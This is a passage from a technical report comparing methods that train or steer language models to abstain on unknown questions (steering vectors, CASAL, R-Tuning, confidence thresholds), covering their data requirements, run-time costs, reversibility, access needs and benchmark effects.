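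With 1,000 known and 1,000 unknown questions per domain, the standard error on the difference between two methods' gaps would be about 2.4 points if their errors were independent. That would be precise enough to detect a difference as large as CASAL's lead over DPO on EntityQA, but not one as small as its lead on PopQA. Each method would also need several training runs, because results can vary as much as GRPO's error ranges on EntityQA.

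### Data, running costs, reversibility and access

Until someone runs such a test, a developer has to choose mostly on practical grounds. The table shows how much data published experiments used, not the minimum required.

| Method | Data for training or building it | Cost at run time | How to undo it | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to abstain | None, or a few examples | A few extra tokens per request | Delete the instruction | Any model |
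| Vector added to every question | 64 matched pairs, plus questions for choosing layer and strength | One addition per token at one layer | Set the strength to zero | Activations |
| Gated vector | 40 questions per topic in SELECT | The addition and the gate | Switch off the gate | Activations |
| CASAL | 640 examples | None | Restore part of one layer | Weights |
| R-Tuning | 5,575 questions from ParaRel | None | Restore the old weights | Weights, or a provider's fine-tuning service |
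| Confidence threshold | Labelled questions for a probe, or none for semantic entropy | A probe reading, or several sampled answers | Lower the threshold | Activations for a probe, repeated answers for semantic entropy |

Labelling with ten sampled answers per question takes 6,400 answers for 640 questions and 128,000 for 12,800. Steering vectors need less data to build, but choosing a layer, strength and gate requires more questions. Yang and colleagues measured CASAL's data efficiency by hallucination rate, which doesn't capture over-refusal, so a developer should check both before relying on so few examples.

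Yang and colleagues object that steering adds computation to every request, but a plain vector adds very little. In Llama 3.1 8B it adds about 4,000 additions per token, while one token takes roughly 12 billion operations by their formula. The practical difficulty is that the software must be able to change activations while the model runs. CASAL avoids this because its changes are in the weights.

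Training CASAL also takes little computation. Yang and colleagues estimate that it uses about a thirtieth as much per token as LoRA fine-tuning, because it runs only one layer at a time. Their estimate excludes the labelling, which every method in their comparison needs, and the pass through the whole model that records the activations. Training took two to five minutes on one high-end graphics processor.

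Steering with a vector is the easiest method to reverse or adjust. A company could use the same model with strong steering for medical questions and none for fiction. Reversing CASAL means replacing one block of weights, at most about 59 million numbers per retrained matrix, and reversing LoRA fine-tuning means removing the added matrices. None of these fine-tuned models has a setting for how cautious to be on a given request.

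The choice of method often depends on access to the model. People who use a closed model through an online service normally can't read or change its activations, and Vasisht and colleagues could test only prompts on GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Steering and CASAL are options mainly for developers who run open-weight models or train their own.

Yang and colleagues found that CASAL barely changed scores on general knowledge (68.0% on MMLU before and after), school maths (77.5% before and 77.0% after) and graduate-level science questions (33.3% before and 33.2% after). The other trained models also stayed within about 2 points of the original model on these tests. Yang and colleagues report no test of safety refusals, which a shift towards or away from abstention could change.
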